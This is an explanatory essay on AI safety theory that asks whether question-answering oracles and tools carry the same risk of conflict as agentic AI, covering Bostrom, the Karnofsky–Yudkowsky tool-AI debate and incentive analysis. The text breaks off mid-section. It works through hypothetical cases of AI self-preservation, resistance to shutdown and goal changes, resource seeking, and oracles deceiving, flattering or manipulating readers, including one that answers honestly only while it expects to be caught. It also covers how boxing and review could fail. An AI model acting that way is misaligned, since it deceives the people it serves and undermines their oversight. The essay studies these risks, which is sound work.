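# Do AI systems that only answer questions pose the same risk of conflict as superintelligent agents?

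## What oracles, tools and agents are, and why a conflict is feared

In the AI safety literature, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. An agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions, usually over many steps, to bring about some outcome. Suppose someone asks both to find a cure for a disease. The oracle prints a plan, with the compounds to test and the trials to run, and stops. The agent orders the compounds, hires a laboratory, recruits patients and continues until the disease is gone or somebody stops it. For well over a decade, researchers have disagreed about how much safer the oracle would be if both systems were far more capable than any person.

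Both programs need to know a great deal of biochemistry and search through a vast number of candidate treatments, and they may well arrive at the same plan. With the oracle, however, a person reads the plan before anything happens and can reject it. The programs may also differ in why they print a plan. A program might print it because it is the most accurate answer to the question, or because of what the reader will do after reading it, and the printout could be identical in either case.

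### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

The usual vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, an encyclopedia entry on a forum that hosted much of this debate, credits him with the name "oracle". Chapter 10 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which Grace (2014) summarised for a reading group in *Superintelligence 15*, sorts very capable systems into four "castes". An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command, then waits for the next one. A sovereign pursues an open-ended mandate, possibly over a very long range, without waiting for further commands. A tool is a system whose designers did not set out to give it goal-directed behaviour. Genies and sovereigns are both agents in the sense above.

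| Caste | What it does with the request for a cure | Can its builders confine it? |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Prints a plan and stops | Yes, since only answers have to get out |
| Genie | Carries out the plan, then waits | Partly, for instance inside a sealed space |
| Sovereign | Works on the disease, and on anything else its mandate covers, without waiting | No |
| Tool | Computes the options and displays them, with no aim of its own | Perhaps, depending on how it works inside |

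The castes can imitate one another. A genie that is only asked questions behaves like an oracle, and an oracle can print step-by-step instructions for whatever a genie would have done, or even the source code for a genie. Bostrom therefore thought that the castes don't differ much in what they could eventually achieve, but do differ in the precautions they permit. The oracle's great attraction is that its builders can "box" it, cutting it off from the world except for one narrow, approved channel. He doubted that a boxed genie would be worth having, because builders who can seal a machine with robot arms inside a room could instead ask it for a blueprint, inspect the blueprint and build the thing themselves. They would lose some speed and convenience.

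The terms "oracle" and "tool" are easy to confuse. An oracle is defined by its output, which is limited to answers, and a tool by its lack of an aim. Grace placed the castes on two axes, goal-directedness (how far a system acts on a set of preferences) and oversight (how much say people keep over what it does), though she admitted that they don't fit neatly. An oracle might be a tool, as a pocket calculator is in its tiny domain, or it might be a full agent that is only permitted to answer. Holden Karnofsky, who proposed tool AI in 2012, was thinking of something like Google Maps, while some of his critics were thinking of a system that also answers questions but schemes within that limit.

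### Why a capable agent might end up working against people

The case for expecting conflict begins with the claim that a highly intelligent system need not have good aims. It does not depend on machines having malice or anything like human emotions. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called this claim the orthogonality thesis. It holds that a system's intelligence, whether low or high, puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be. A final goal is one sought for its own sake. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A system could be extremely skilled at all of these and have calculating the decimals of pi as its only final goal. The thesis is only about what is possible, and Bostrom added in a footnote that it does not imply that it would be easy to give a system the goal one wants.

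Instrumental goals are things worth seeking because they help with almost any other aim. An agent whose final goal is to eliminate the disease has a reason to stay in operation, even if its designers never gave it any concern for its own survival, because it can't cure anyone once it is switched off. It also has a reason to stop its operators from rewriting its goal, since the rewritten system would do less about the disease. Money, computers and laboratory space are worth seeking too, because they raise its odds of success. An agent built to make paperclips would have the same instrumental goals.

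Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, had already argued that almost all self-improving systems would protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom disliked the word. Most adults in modern societies file tax returns because not filing would get in the way of nearly everything else they want, but nobody would say that they have a drive to do it. His complaint is fair, because a reader who imagines an urge to survive will look for signs of one, even though a system could protect itself only because it calculates that doing so serves its goals.

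The last step in the argument concerns people, who can switch the system off or retrain it, and who occupy land and use energy that it could use for something else. Bostrom wrote, "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources." An agent may cooperate with people for as long as that is the best route to its goal. If it comes to expect more decimals of pi from getting rid of them, it stops cooperating, and Bostrom warned that this change could be instant. A long record of helpful conduct would therefore be weak evidence of how the agent will behave later.

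A modest goal may not prevent this. Bostrom's counterexample is an agent that has to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can still raise the probability that there are 32 and that each meets the specification, by checking again and then by acquiring better equipment to check with. Each check is worth less than the one before, but if checking carries no penalty and no other action scores higher, the agent never stops. This depends on there being no penalty, since even a small one for using effort or resources would eventually end the checking.

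Bostrom hedged the thesis in other ways too. His argument for self-preservation applies to a goal that extends some way into the future. An agent that lacks the technology to turn raw resources into something useful, or that is surrounded by equally strong rivals, may find that acquiring more is not worth the effort. An agent might even change its own final goals deliberately, for example to become a partner whose promises others can trust. Omohundro makes a bolder claim in his abstract, about advanced systems "of any design", but the derivation he outlines there starts from systems that seek goals. This matters for oracles because the argument does not apply to a system that has no goal concerning the future.

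Turner and colleagues (2021) turned part of this reasoning into a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They worked with Markov decision processes, simplified worlds with a finite set of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the most reward over time. Suppose action A leaves open all the long-run outcomes that action B does, up to a relabelling of the states, and others too. Then for most reward functions, a sufficiently patient optimal policy favours A. "Most" here means that if one shuffles the same rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many shufflings favour A as favour B.

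For example, suppose an agent can end up in any of ten final states. One is "switched off", and the agent can reach the other nine only by avoiding the switch. Each state is given a different reward at random, and the agent is patient enough that only the reward of its final state matters. The chance that "switched off" has the highest reward is 1 in 10. In the other nine cases out of ten, the optimal policy is to avoid the switch, even though none of the rewards is for survival itself.

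The theorem is narrower than its title may suggest. It describes optimal policies in worlds with the right kind of symmetry, and a trained neural network is not an optimal policy for anything very complicated. Developers also choose rewards rather than drawing them at random, and the trained network may not pursue the reward. The agent must also value later rewards, because keeping future options open is worth nothing to an agent that counts only the reward from its next step. The mathematics therefore supports a conditional claim about systems that plan well over a long horizon. Theorems about optimal policies cannot establish whether a given question-answering system is one of them.

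### Five conditions for a conflict

The argument bundles together several assumptions, and a system that only answers questions might satisfy some of them and not others. It helps to pull them apart. The division into five below is new here: neither Omohundro nor Bostrom drew it up, though each item comes out of the reasoning above. For a conflict between an AI system and people, there has to be:

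1. **Outputs chosen for their effects.** The system selects what it emits because of what will happen afterwards, and not just because the output is correct.
2. **An aim people do not share.** The outcome it selects for is one that people would oppose if they understood it.
3. **An aim reaching beyond the present answer.** If nothing that happens after the answer counts, staying switched on for tomorrow is worth nothing.
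4. **Means to act.** These may be robot arms, network access, a bank account, or a reader who follows the system's advice.
5. **Enough ability to prevail.** A weak system that works against its operators is a nuisance, and they fix it.

The agent that sets out to cure the disease meets conditions 1, 3 and 4 by design, so it is safe only if it has the right aim or is too weak to win. A pocket calculator meets none of the five in any meaningful sense. The oracle, by design, meets condition 4 only through the text it gives a reader. It may or may not meet conditions 1 and 3, depending on how its builders designed and trained it.

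LawZero, a research organisation developing a predictor called Scientist AI that is meant to have no goals of its own, uses a coarser division. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defines agency by three properties. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A weighing scale can only display a number, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome in the environment to another, all else being equal. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge efficiently, including through memory and reasoning. All three come in degrees, and a system counts as agentic to the extent that it has a high degree of all three.

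Affordances correspond to condition 4, and intelligence supplies most of condition 5. Goal-directedness covers the first three conditions, which are listed separately because a system can be highly goal-directed without giving people reason to fear a conflict. Fornasiere and colleagues give a chess engine as an example of a goal-directed system, because it prefers winning to losing. It chooses its moves for their effects, but its aim is limited to the game and people don't object to its winning, so nobody needs to fear a conflict with it.

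They also hold that removing any one pillar substantially reduces the risk. Their example is a very intelligent and strongly goal-directed system with no affordances, which cannot affect the world. That is true, but any oracle worth building would have some affordances, because people would read its answers. If the readers include the health ministry, the oracle has a considerable affordance, even though it only outputs text.

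Conditions 1 to 3 all require someone to say what a system is aiming at, and Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure this objectively. Under one definition they examine, a system is goal-directed to the extent that it behaves as one would predict if it were optimising for the goal. They apply this to a mouse in a maze with no cheese. Random wandering is as good a strategy as any there, so watching the mouse cannot reveal whether it is after cheese. Even when the maze does contain cheese, it is still unclear whether the mouse wants that piece, any piece, or just to stop being hungry. They conclude that a goal-directedness score measures how well a formal model fits a system and is not a fact about the system alone.

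This is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to have measured a system's goals, but it does less to weaken the fear of conflict. Rajcic and Søgaard's counterpart to the cheese-seeking mouse is a language model that blocks administrator access to the server it runs on. If the operators keep losing that access, they have a problem however one describes the model's goal.

### Conflict, misuse and honest error

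An AI system could cause deaths without any conflict in the sense used here, which requires that the system steer toward outcomes people would oppose and work against their attempts to stop it. In misuse, the harmful aim belongs to a person. Fornasiere and colleagues give the example of a user who asks what an expert chemist would do, in the user's position, to synthesise LSD. A system that answers correctly has done what its user wanted. Bostrom considered misuse on a larger scale, in which whoever owns a superintelligent oracle gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. He counted this against oracles when he compared them with sovereigns, which could at least in principle be built to favour nobody.

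Honest error involves no harmful aim by the AI or its user. In his account of tool AI, which Grace (2014) quotes at length in *Superintelligence 16*, Karnofsky accepts that a tool may misinterpret a question, score the options badly and rank the wrong one first. Suppose a doctor asks for the most effective treatment, meaning the one that helps the most patients recover, but the program ranks the options by how fast they clear the symptoms. The doctor notices, rewords the question and gets a better list. However bad the first list was, this is not a conflict, because the program does nothing to hinder the correction.

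Some harmful answers fall between error and conflict. Suppose someone asks for a plan to eliminate a disease, and the system's search finds one that satisfies the wording by killing everyone who carries it. Bostrom called such results perverse instantiation, and he pointed out that an oracle can cause one as surely as a genie can if the user follows the plan. If the plan came out on top merely because it met the stated criterion, this is an error, and a careful reader can catch it. If the system also worded the plan so that the reader would not notice the flaw, it has started to work against the reader, which makes this a case of conflict.

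### Where language models fit

Bostrom wrote before the language models that now answer most people's questions existed. Developers train these models in two broad stages. In the first, a neural network takes a passage of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training then adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to make the token that actually came next more probable. The usual penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network assigned to the correct token. The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was 50 per cent and about 4.6 if it was 1 per cent. Developers repeat this process over an enormous body of text.

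A model at this stage is a predictor. Fornasiere and colleagues regard it as not goal-directed relative to the text it learned from, since its training favours no outcome over another. But they add that people write to persuade, entertain and coordinate, so a network that predicts their writing also learns how people pursue goals through language. If a prompt sets up a goal, the likely continuation is what someone with that goal would write, and the model will often produce it.

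In the second stage, developers train the model on examples of instructions and good responses, and then usually by reinforcement learning. The model produces an output, the output is scored, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The score may come from human raters, from a second network trained to imitate their judgments, or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. With reinforcement learning, the model is no longer trained only to match existing text.

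The same finished model can then serve as a chatbot or as an agent. In a chatbot, a person reads the model's text. To make an agent, developers add a scaffold, which is ordinary code that runs the search queries or commands the model writes and adds the results to its input. This cycle repeats until the job is done. At each turn the model produces text, just as it does in a chatbot. Connecting a model to a scaffold changes condition 4 without any retraining, and disconnecting it leaves in place whatever aims training produced.

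## Programs that report the best plan but do not carry it out

A system that cannot act may still have an aim. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought that a very capable program could lack both the power to act and an aim. His *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) explained why GiveWell would not recommend donations to the Singularity Institute, a charity that hoped to make future AI safe by giving it the right goals. He put the chance of catastrophe from switching on a superintelligent agent at more than 90 per cent, even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the argument that its goals were right. But he objected that the institute assumed a powerful AI would be an agent.

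Karnofsky's model for this kind of program was Google Maps. It considers several routes, scores each by factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. The scores don't depend on whether the driver takes the route, so nothing in the program's design rewards tricking anyone into taking it. Karnofsky thought nearly all software could work this way. Even Watson, the IBM program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could display its leading candidate answers with a score for each.

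### From the request to the printout

Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs with two steps. In step 1, both work out which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. In step 2, an agent carries out A, while a tool summarises the calculation, including the intermediate outcomes A would probably cause and which other actions score well.

He had already written this out as code in a correspondence with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute. Slightly simplified, the program that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) discussed looks like this:

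```
score = build_score(request)
for each action in possible_actions:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    value = score(outcome)
    if value > best_value:
        best_value = value
        best_action = action
report(best_action)
```

Suppose a doctor asks for the treatment that cures the most patients. The first line turns the request into a formula, here the number of patients out of 100 who recover. Karnofsky assumed that the program would understand the request about as well as a person would. The loop then takes the possible treatments one at a time. For the first, `predict` estimates from stored medical data that 60 patients will recover, and the program keeps this treatment because it is the best so far. The second treatment gets 75 and replaces the first. The third gets 71, so the program rejects it. After the loop has checked every treatment, the last line displays the second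 one. Karnofsky imagined `report` as an interface, like the Google Maps display, that would break the treatment into parts and show predictions for different dates and under different assumptions.

If a programmer replaces `report` with a command to carry out the treatment, the program becomes an agent. One commenter on Karnofsky's post asked, in *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"*, how a tool with orders to optimise a function differs from an agent with the same function built in. The two do not differ in step 1, but the tool's loop chooses only among treatments, and nothing in its code chooses among ways of reporting them. The program displays the second treatment because 75 is the largest number on the list, and no number in the program goes down if the doctor ignores it. Karnofsky therefore called it a category error to say that such a program "wants" anything,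 and he saw no reason to expect its second step to deceive.

A participant in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a LessWrong discussion of the argument, interpreted the tool as a decision procedure without its own utility function (a formula that scores outcomes). The user supplies a new one with each request. On that reading, the program keeps no goal from one question to the next, so staying switched on would not serve any goal it has.

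The fixed data set also keeps the program from acting in the world to gather information. A program free to collect any data that would improve its predictions about treatments might run experiments on patients. Tallinn had a more extreme worry, that the program might turn the whole planet into computing hardware to produce or check an answer. Karnofsky's tool uses only the data it already has, plus perhaps a short list of harmless queries that its programmers have approved. If more data would help, it prints a recommendation to collect them, with the reasons.

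Tallinn also proposed a test for people who believe their oracle is safe. They would ask it an extremely hard question, such as whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check, and explain what guarantees that the attempt to answer has no harmful side effects. Karnofsky dismissed this, though his design provides most of an answer. A program with fixed data, fixed hardware and a time limit would eventually stop and print that it had found nothing.

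Karnofsky asked Tallinn which of the functions worried him. Tallinn picked `predict` and called it a rug that hid all the potential problems. Karnofsky replied that a computer comparing several actions must be able to estimate the consequences of each without performing any of them, as people do. That is true of prediction in general, but by Karnofsky's own account `predict` was the one function that had to exceed what people and computers could then do, and neither man could say how it would work inside. Tallinn finally put the probability at under 1 per cent that the first general AI would be a program of this kind, that it would have no side effects, and that nobody would use it to build another kind. The first and third conditions are guesses about what people will do, so his figure is weak evidence about whether the design is safe.

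### Whether thinking needs goals

Karnofsky found one earlier text that came close to his proposal, the 2008 essay *Dreams of Friendliness* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute. Yudkowsky claimed that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think. Nearly every way of filling a computer's memory is gibberish, so very few would produce a superhuman answer. To print such an answer, Yudkowsky argued, a program must be a powerful optimiser that plans what to learn, distils what it observes, picks one answer from all possible ones and improves its own code.

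Karnofsky found this vague. Existing software searches for narrow targets and just displays what it finds, and the essay didn't explain why a more powerful search could not do the same.

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky used "goal" in different senses. A route planner needs an internal criterion, such as the shortest driving time, to rank routes, but that criterion doesn't give it a preference about where the driver ends up. Yudkowsky's argument establishes that a question-answering program needs criteria of this kind. His case that it needs more than that rests on two items on his list, planning what to learn and rewriting its own code, which involve choices about the world or the program's own future. Karnofsky's tool makes neither choice itself, because it reads fixed data and can at most suggest changes to its code.

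### The four parts Karnofsky left unexplained

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky (2012) argued that Karnofsky's plain-English description of the tool hid most of the difficulty of building it, and that overcoming this difficulty would take the same specialists as building a safe agent. He counted four "magical" parts, whose workings nobody had yet described: understanding what the user wants, predicting the consequences of actions, searching among plans, and explaining the result. He did not call the tool impossible or a bad idea.

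The problem with the first two came up in the comments below his reply. Karnofsky had suggested having AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent, print its policy instead of following it. Yudkowsky pointed out that AIXI's formula scores only the agent's own sensory input. Someone could therefore ask it for the policy that produces the most reports of recovered patients, but not the most actual recoveries, and the best way to get reports may be to fake them. AIXI also predicts its input by combining every program that could generate it, so its model of the world need not contain anything a person would recognise as a patient.

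The loop in Karnofsky's code tries every possible action, which no real program could do. If a plan has 20 steps with 10 options at each, there are 10²⁰ possible plans, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need more than 3,000 years. Real route planners take shortcuts, and some of the faster ones guarantee only a route within a known factor of the best. For harder problems, Yudkowsky argued, the answer depends both on the formula and on which plans the search method can easily generate.

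His example was Rubik's Cube. Mathematicians took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a method that solves any position in 20 or fewer. They did it by studying the puzzle's structure and writing new programs. A tool that outdid them would also have to do original research and write programs. A commenter under the reply thought such a system would be far more effective than a chess program with a simple fixed search, and potentially far riskier. This partly supports Tallinn's complaint about the rug, because a programmer who reads a short loop can see what it does, but not what the programs it writes will do.

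Explaining the result may be the hardest of the four. If Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, reports that you must move a pawn or lose, the full reason is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a tool reports that a DNA sequence produces a protein that cures cancer, people can't confirm by reasoning that the protein will even fold into the shape the tool predicts.

Karnofsky proposed that a fixed procedure, not driven by a utility function, print the plan and answer questions about it. Yudkowsky granted that somebody might build a superhuman planner whose thoughts people could read, or one that translated its thoughts without reasoning about what readers would understand, but he expected this to be hard at the very least. A fixed procedure must also select which effects to mention. If one of two plans for getting someone's grandmother out of a burning house would destroy her music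 collection, a program that lacks the information that people value music may describe both plans identically. It might also offer to free up storage space without mentioning that doing so would overwrite everybody's music. A program that listed every effect would produce a list too long for anyone to read in full.

Karnofsky replied that software developers deal with this all the time. He couldn't make sense of a dump of Google Maps' calculations, but the map on the screen shows him what he needs, and developers improve such displays by trying them out. Yudkowsky's counterexample was the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict which films people would like. It blended 107 algorithms, and he doubted anybody could say why it recommended a given film. Karnofsky suspected its developers had good ways of finding out. The exchange ended without either of them checking.

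Their disagreement depends on whether a fixed display is enough to explain the plan. If it is, Karnofsky is right that the tool has no motive to mislead. But if readers can understand a superhuman plan only when the program tailors the explanation to them, `report` must also search among explanations, and that search needs its own score. "Just make suggestions" doesn't define that score, so Yudkowsky called the phrase "just more English", meaning that it was not yet a specification.

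### The cheapest cure

Yudkowsky's example of what can go wrong came from a commenter, Viliam_Bur. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that he can't, that he will die soon whatever he does, and that the report is 99.999 per cent reliable. The patient despairs and ends his life, which meets the request because the disease is gone and no money was spent on a cure. Whether a program would choose this message depends on how it scores messages. Yudkowsky considered three ways of scoring them, and invented numbers can illustrate what each one rewards.

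Suppose the program scores messages by how accurate the patient's beliefs are after reading. A bleak message that drives him to suicide can then get a better score than an honest one, because his death makes the bleak message accurate. Say a treatment works nine times out of ten, and the honest message tells him so. He takes the treatment and is 90 per cent confident that he will recover. With the logarithmic penalty that developers use for language models, the average penalty for his belief is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303, or about 0.33. The bleak message leaves him 99.999 per cent sure that he will die soon. If that message always drives him to suicide, he is right, and the penalty is only 0.00001.

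If the program instead scores messages by the patient's health, the bleak message ranks last. But suppose the treatment has frightening side effects, so that only 70 of 100 patients accept it when told the truth, and 63 recover. If the program claims that the treatment is harmless and never fails, 90 accept it and 81 recover, which is 18 more than with the truth. The program therefore deceives its patients, even though its goal matches theirs in the sense that its formula ranks their recovery highest.

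If a program scores its messages by how happy a patient will be, the highest-scoring message might be one that persuades him to take a drug that keeps him euphoric, even if the message is false and the drug is bad for his health.

Each of these programs meets condition 1, since it chooses its words for their effect on what the patient will believe, do or feel. The example is a warning to any programmer who finds the fixed display useless and tries to improve it with a formula. It does not prove that Karnofsky's tool would kill anybody, because his program, as he described it, does not meet condition 1.

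Some formulas are better than these three. A program could score each message by how well the patient then answers questions about its forecast for the treatment, and ignore whatever he does next. The bleak message would score badly, because the forecast is that nine in ten treated patients recover. The program would still choose words for their effect on the patient, but only his understanding of the forecast would count. Writing that formula would require an exact definition of "understanding", and Yudkowsky thought Karnofsky had left out this sort of work.

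Readers' reactions can also affect the score without any change to `report`. A commenter in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* asked what `predict` is supposed to assume. Karnofsky's code is consistent with two readings. `predict` could estimate what happens if people carry out a treatment, in which case the reader's reaction to the printout never enters the score. Or it could estimate what happens if this program outputs the treatment's name. The loop then ranks possible printouts by what people will do when they see them, and the program meets condition 1 even though its display is fixed.

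### What a person's approval catches

A program with no motive to mislead can still print a perverse instantiation, a plan that meets the stated goal in a way its users never intended. *Tools versus agents*, another response to Karnofsky, describes a tool that is asked to prevent human suffering and offers two plans, one of which is to kill all humans. A person reading the list would reject that plan at once, whereas an agent with the same formula might already have started carrying it out. Human approval works well when a plan is obviously horrible or when its summary mentions what is wrong with it.

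Having a person review the top plans works less well against flaws that a search tends to find. Suppose a program examines a million plans for a doctor, and one in 10,000 meets the wording of her request in an unintended way that scores higher than any plan that does what she meant. About 100 such plans then fill the top 100 places on the list, and she sees nothing else if she reads only the top ten. This happens because the scoring formula differs slightly from what she meant, even though the program hides nothing from her. A stronger search would make the problem worse by finding more of the unintended plans.

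Whether the user notices a problem with the plan depends on what she can check. Someone who doubts a solution to Rubik's Cube can make the 20 turns and see whether it works. A laboratory can make a protein and see how it folds, even if nobody can follow the reasoning behind it, which somewhat weakens Yudkowsky's example. But such a test detects only what it was designed to measure. A trial that counts recoveries over six months won't reveal damage that appears after ten years, and some plans, such as releasing a modified virus to spread immunity, can't be tried on a small scale and then undone. The plan might also be the source code for an agent, in which case approving the plan launches the agent.

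The repair Karnofsky proposed in the comments was to examine the printed policy and, if it looked destructive, keep adjusting the program until it printed one that appeared safe and desirable. People debug software this way, and it removes the faults they can see. But it also selects for plans that look safe, whether or not they are, and a dangerous plan can get through without any deception by the program. If every plan the program prints is dangerous, and a reviewer misses the danger one time in ten, the chance that at least one gets through in ten rounds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent.

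Karnofsky told Tallinn that the tool would be dangerous in the hands of someone greedy or malicious, but safe with a well-meaning user who let other people put checks on him. He was right about misuse, because requiring the user's approval doesn't prevent harm that the user wants. But he was too confident about the well-meaning user, who could follow a plan with a flaw that nobody spotted, although that would be an honest error rather than a conflict.

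Measured against the five conditions for a conflict, his program comes out as follows.

| Condition | A tool that reports plans |
|---|---|
| Outputs chosen for their effects | No, if the display is fixed and `predict` assumes that people carry out the plan. Yes, if the program ranks messages by how readers respond |
| An aim people do not share | The formula may differ from what the user meant, but it only ranks plans |
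| An aim reaching beyond the present answer | No. The formula may concern the distant future, but the program does nothing to bring that future about |
| Means to act | Only through a reader who follows the plan |
| Enough ability to prevail | Yes, if its plans are beyond what people can devise or check |

Such a tool could contribute to a catastrophe, but it would not work against its users. The first row matters most, and a programmer can settle it only by controlling what `predict` assumes and how `report` chooses its words. Karnofsky's claim was about AI whose programmers can separate the calculation from what the program does with the result. Language models don't fit that description well. When one recommends a treatment, the same network chooses the treatment and words the recommendation, and nobody wrote a `report` function that an engineer could check to see whether it is fixed.

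## Systems whose goal is to answer well

Karnofsky's tool has no aim, but an oracle can also be an agent that is only permitted to answer questions. Its builders can restrict what it can do, or they can choose what it aims at. *Superintelligence 15* summarizes Bostrom's account, in which the second approach is called motivation selection. The natural aim is to answer well.

Bostrom also thought that an oracle might be useful even if its goals differed from its owner's. That is plausible for answers the owner can check, such as the factors of a large number. But according to LessWrong's encyclopedia entry, an oracle with goals is safe only if those goals are fully compatible with human ones. Anyone able to specify such goals could build a friendly agent instead. This objection is serious for an oracle whose goal depends on what happens after it answers, but much weaker for one that can gain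 nothing once it has answered.

### Three ways to score an oracle

Suppose an oracle gets 80 per cent of its answers right. It is working on one question and expects 999 more. Extra computing power would raise its accuracy on those 999 to 90 per cent. It could get this computing power by giving an answer to the current question that is certainly wrong, perhaps one that persuades the reader to fund an upgrade.

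| Answer to the present question | Expected correct now | Expected correct later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most accurate one | 0.8 | 799.2 | 800.0 |
| The one that wins the extra power | 0 | 899.1 | 899.1 |

If the oracle's goal is total accuracy over all its questions, it does better by giving the wrong answer, which loses 0.8 of a correct answer now and gains 99.9 later. An oracle that aims only for accuracy on the present question would lose the same 0.8 and gain nothing, because the extra power arrives too late to help with that question.

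Whether the trick would be worthwhile for the first oracle depends on what would happen if it failed. If a failed attempt had no consequences, a 1 in 100 chance of success would be enough. If a failed attempt led the operators to switch the oracle off, it would also lose the 799 later answers, so the attempt would be worthwhile only with a chance of success above 89 per cent (800 ÷ 899.1). An oracle that reasoned this way would answer honestly for as long as it expected to be caught.

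An oracle scored on total accuracy also has a reason to stay in operation and to influence which questions people ask. Yudkowsky's *Dreams of Friendliness* describes an extreme case in which the system fills the world with tiny users asking tiny questions. A score that only counts correct answers would reward this, because an easy question counts as much as a hard one.

An objective can also fall between these two, by counting each later answer only γ times as much as the one before it, where γ is between 0 and 1. The trick then gains about 0.1 × γ/(1 − γ) on later answers, which is less than the 0.8 it loses on the current one if γ is below 8/9. Moderate discounting may not be enough if the answer that wins the power is only slightly less accurate than the best one. If it is 79 per cent accurate instead of 80, for example, the trick produces a net gain whenever γ is above 1/11. Only γ =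 0, which is the single-question objective, rules out a net gain however small the loss of accuracy.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, give another reason for limiting an oracle's reward to its next answer. An oracle that was also rewarded for later answers might spread a plan over several answers, each harmless on its own, and a reviewer who checked them one at a time would approve them all.

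An oracle could instead aim for the asker's approval, which is closer to how developers train chatbots. Suppose the asker holds firm but mistaken opinions on 50 of the 1,000 questions and gives low ratings to any answer that disagrees. The highest-scoring oracle agrees with the asker on those 50 and tells the truth on the rest. If it knows all the answers, it is still right 95 per cent of the time, but it is wrong on the questions where the asker most needs correcting. If its goal is total approval across all future answers, it also has a reason to seek computing power and to stay switched on.

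Limiting a system's goal to the current question may not remove its reason to acquire more computing power, because that power could also help with the current question, as in Tallinn's worry about a planet turned into hardware. An oracle can't get that power in time if it runs on fixed hardware and its only output is the answer, but a system that can rent servers or run commands while it works could. Limiting the goal to one question therefore helps much less if the system can take other actions before it answers.

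### A test for what is worth controlling

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a general method for finding such incentives. The method starts with a diagram of the system's decision, its score and everything relevant in between, with an arrow from each item to whatever it directly affects. The system can have an incentive to control an item only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision through that item to the score.

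The formal definition uses a thought experiment in which the oracle's answer stays the same but the reader reacts as if the oracle had given a different one. If this changes the expected score under every optimal policy, the oracle has what Everitt and colleagues call an instrumental control incentive on the reader's reaction. They prove that this incentive requires a path in the diagram from the answer through the reader's reaction to the score, and that for any diagram with such a path, some choice of numbers produces the incentive.

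*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) explains the two halves of a path with the example of a lecturer. Even a lecturer who could magically control anything would have no reason to control something that didn't affect their goals. Without magic, the lecturer can control only what their decision influences.

For an oracle, the reader's reaction is the item to look for:

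| Objective | Path through the reader's reaction |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on this question, about a settled fact | None |
| Accuracy on this question, about an event the reader can affect | Answer → reaction → event → score |
| Total accuracy | Answer → reaction → computing power or later questions → score |
| Approval | Answer → reaction → score |

When an oracle is scored on the accuracy of each answer, the reader's reaction to an answer about the melting point of tin doesn't affect the score, because tin melts at the same temperature regardless. But if the question is whether a bank will fail, the answer may start a run on the bank and make itself true. Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle, which is scored only when nobody reads its answer, is one attempt to prevent this. If the goal is total accuracy over many answers, even an answer about tin can affect the score, because a pleased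 reader may buy the oracle a faster computer that makes its later answers more accurate. If the goal is approval, the reader's reaction to any answer affects the score directly.

Everitt and colleagues apply the test to a system that recommends posts and earns a point for each click. The posts influence the user's opinions, which influence the clicks, so the system may have an incentive to change those opinions. For example, it might show posts that stir up strong emotions if emotional users click more predictably. Their solution is to reward the system instead for clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. Changing the user's opinions then has no effect on the score, but the system still has an incentive to find posts the user would like. This works only if the model's predictions leave out the effect of earlier posts on the user.

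Developers make a similar change when they train a chatbot with a second network that imitates human ratings. The score then comes from the network rather than from the person who later reads the answer, so a diagram of one training step no longer has a path through that person. But if the original raters preferred flattery, the network will have learned to reward it, and the chatbot will flatter readers even though their reactions never affect its score. Everitt and colleagues deliberately exclude such side effects from their definition, because the policy influences something without using it to raise the score. A chatbot with no incentive to manipulate readers can therefore still mislead them.

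The test has other limits, which Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. It can't compare the strength of two incentives, so it treats a one-in-a-million chance of getting a better computer the same as a near-certain one. The designer must also know the causal relationships. One who forgets that satisfied readers pay for upgrades will leave that path out of the diagram and get a falsely reassuring result. These diagrams are also poorly suited to relationships that change over time.

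### A short-horizon system with a proof

A system that counts only immediate reward is called myopic. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, designed a system that is myopic in a slightly looser sense. It maximises its total reward over the current episode, a session with a fixed maximum length, and gives no weight to anything that happens later. During an episode the system prints text, and a human operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. Physical containment keeps the system from affecting the outside world until the episode's rewards are final.

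The system learns by weighing many possible models of its environment, and it plans with the most probable one. At first a human mentor often takes over for a whole episode, especially when the system is likely to learn a lot from watching. The mentor takes over less often as the system has less left to learn.

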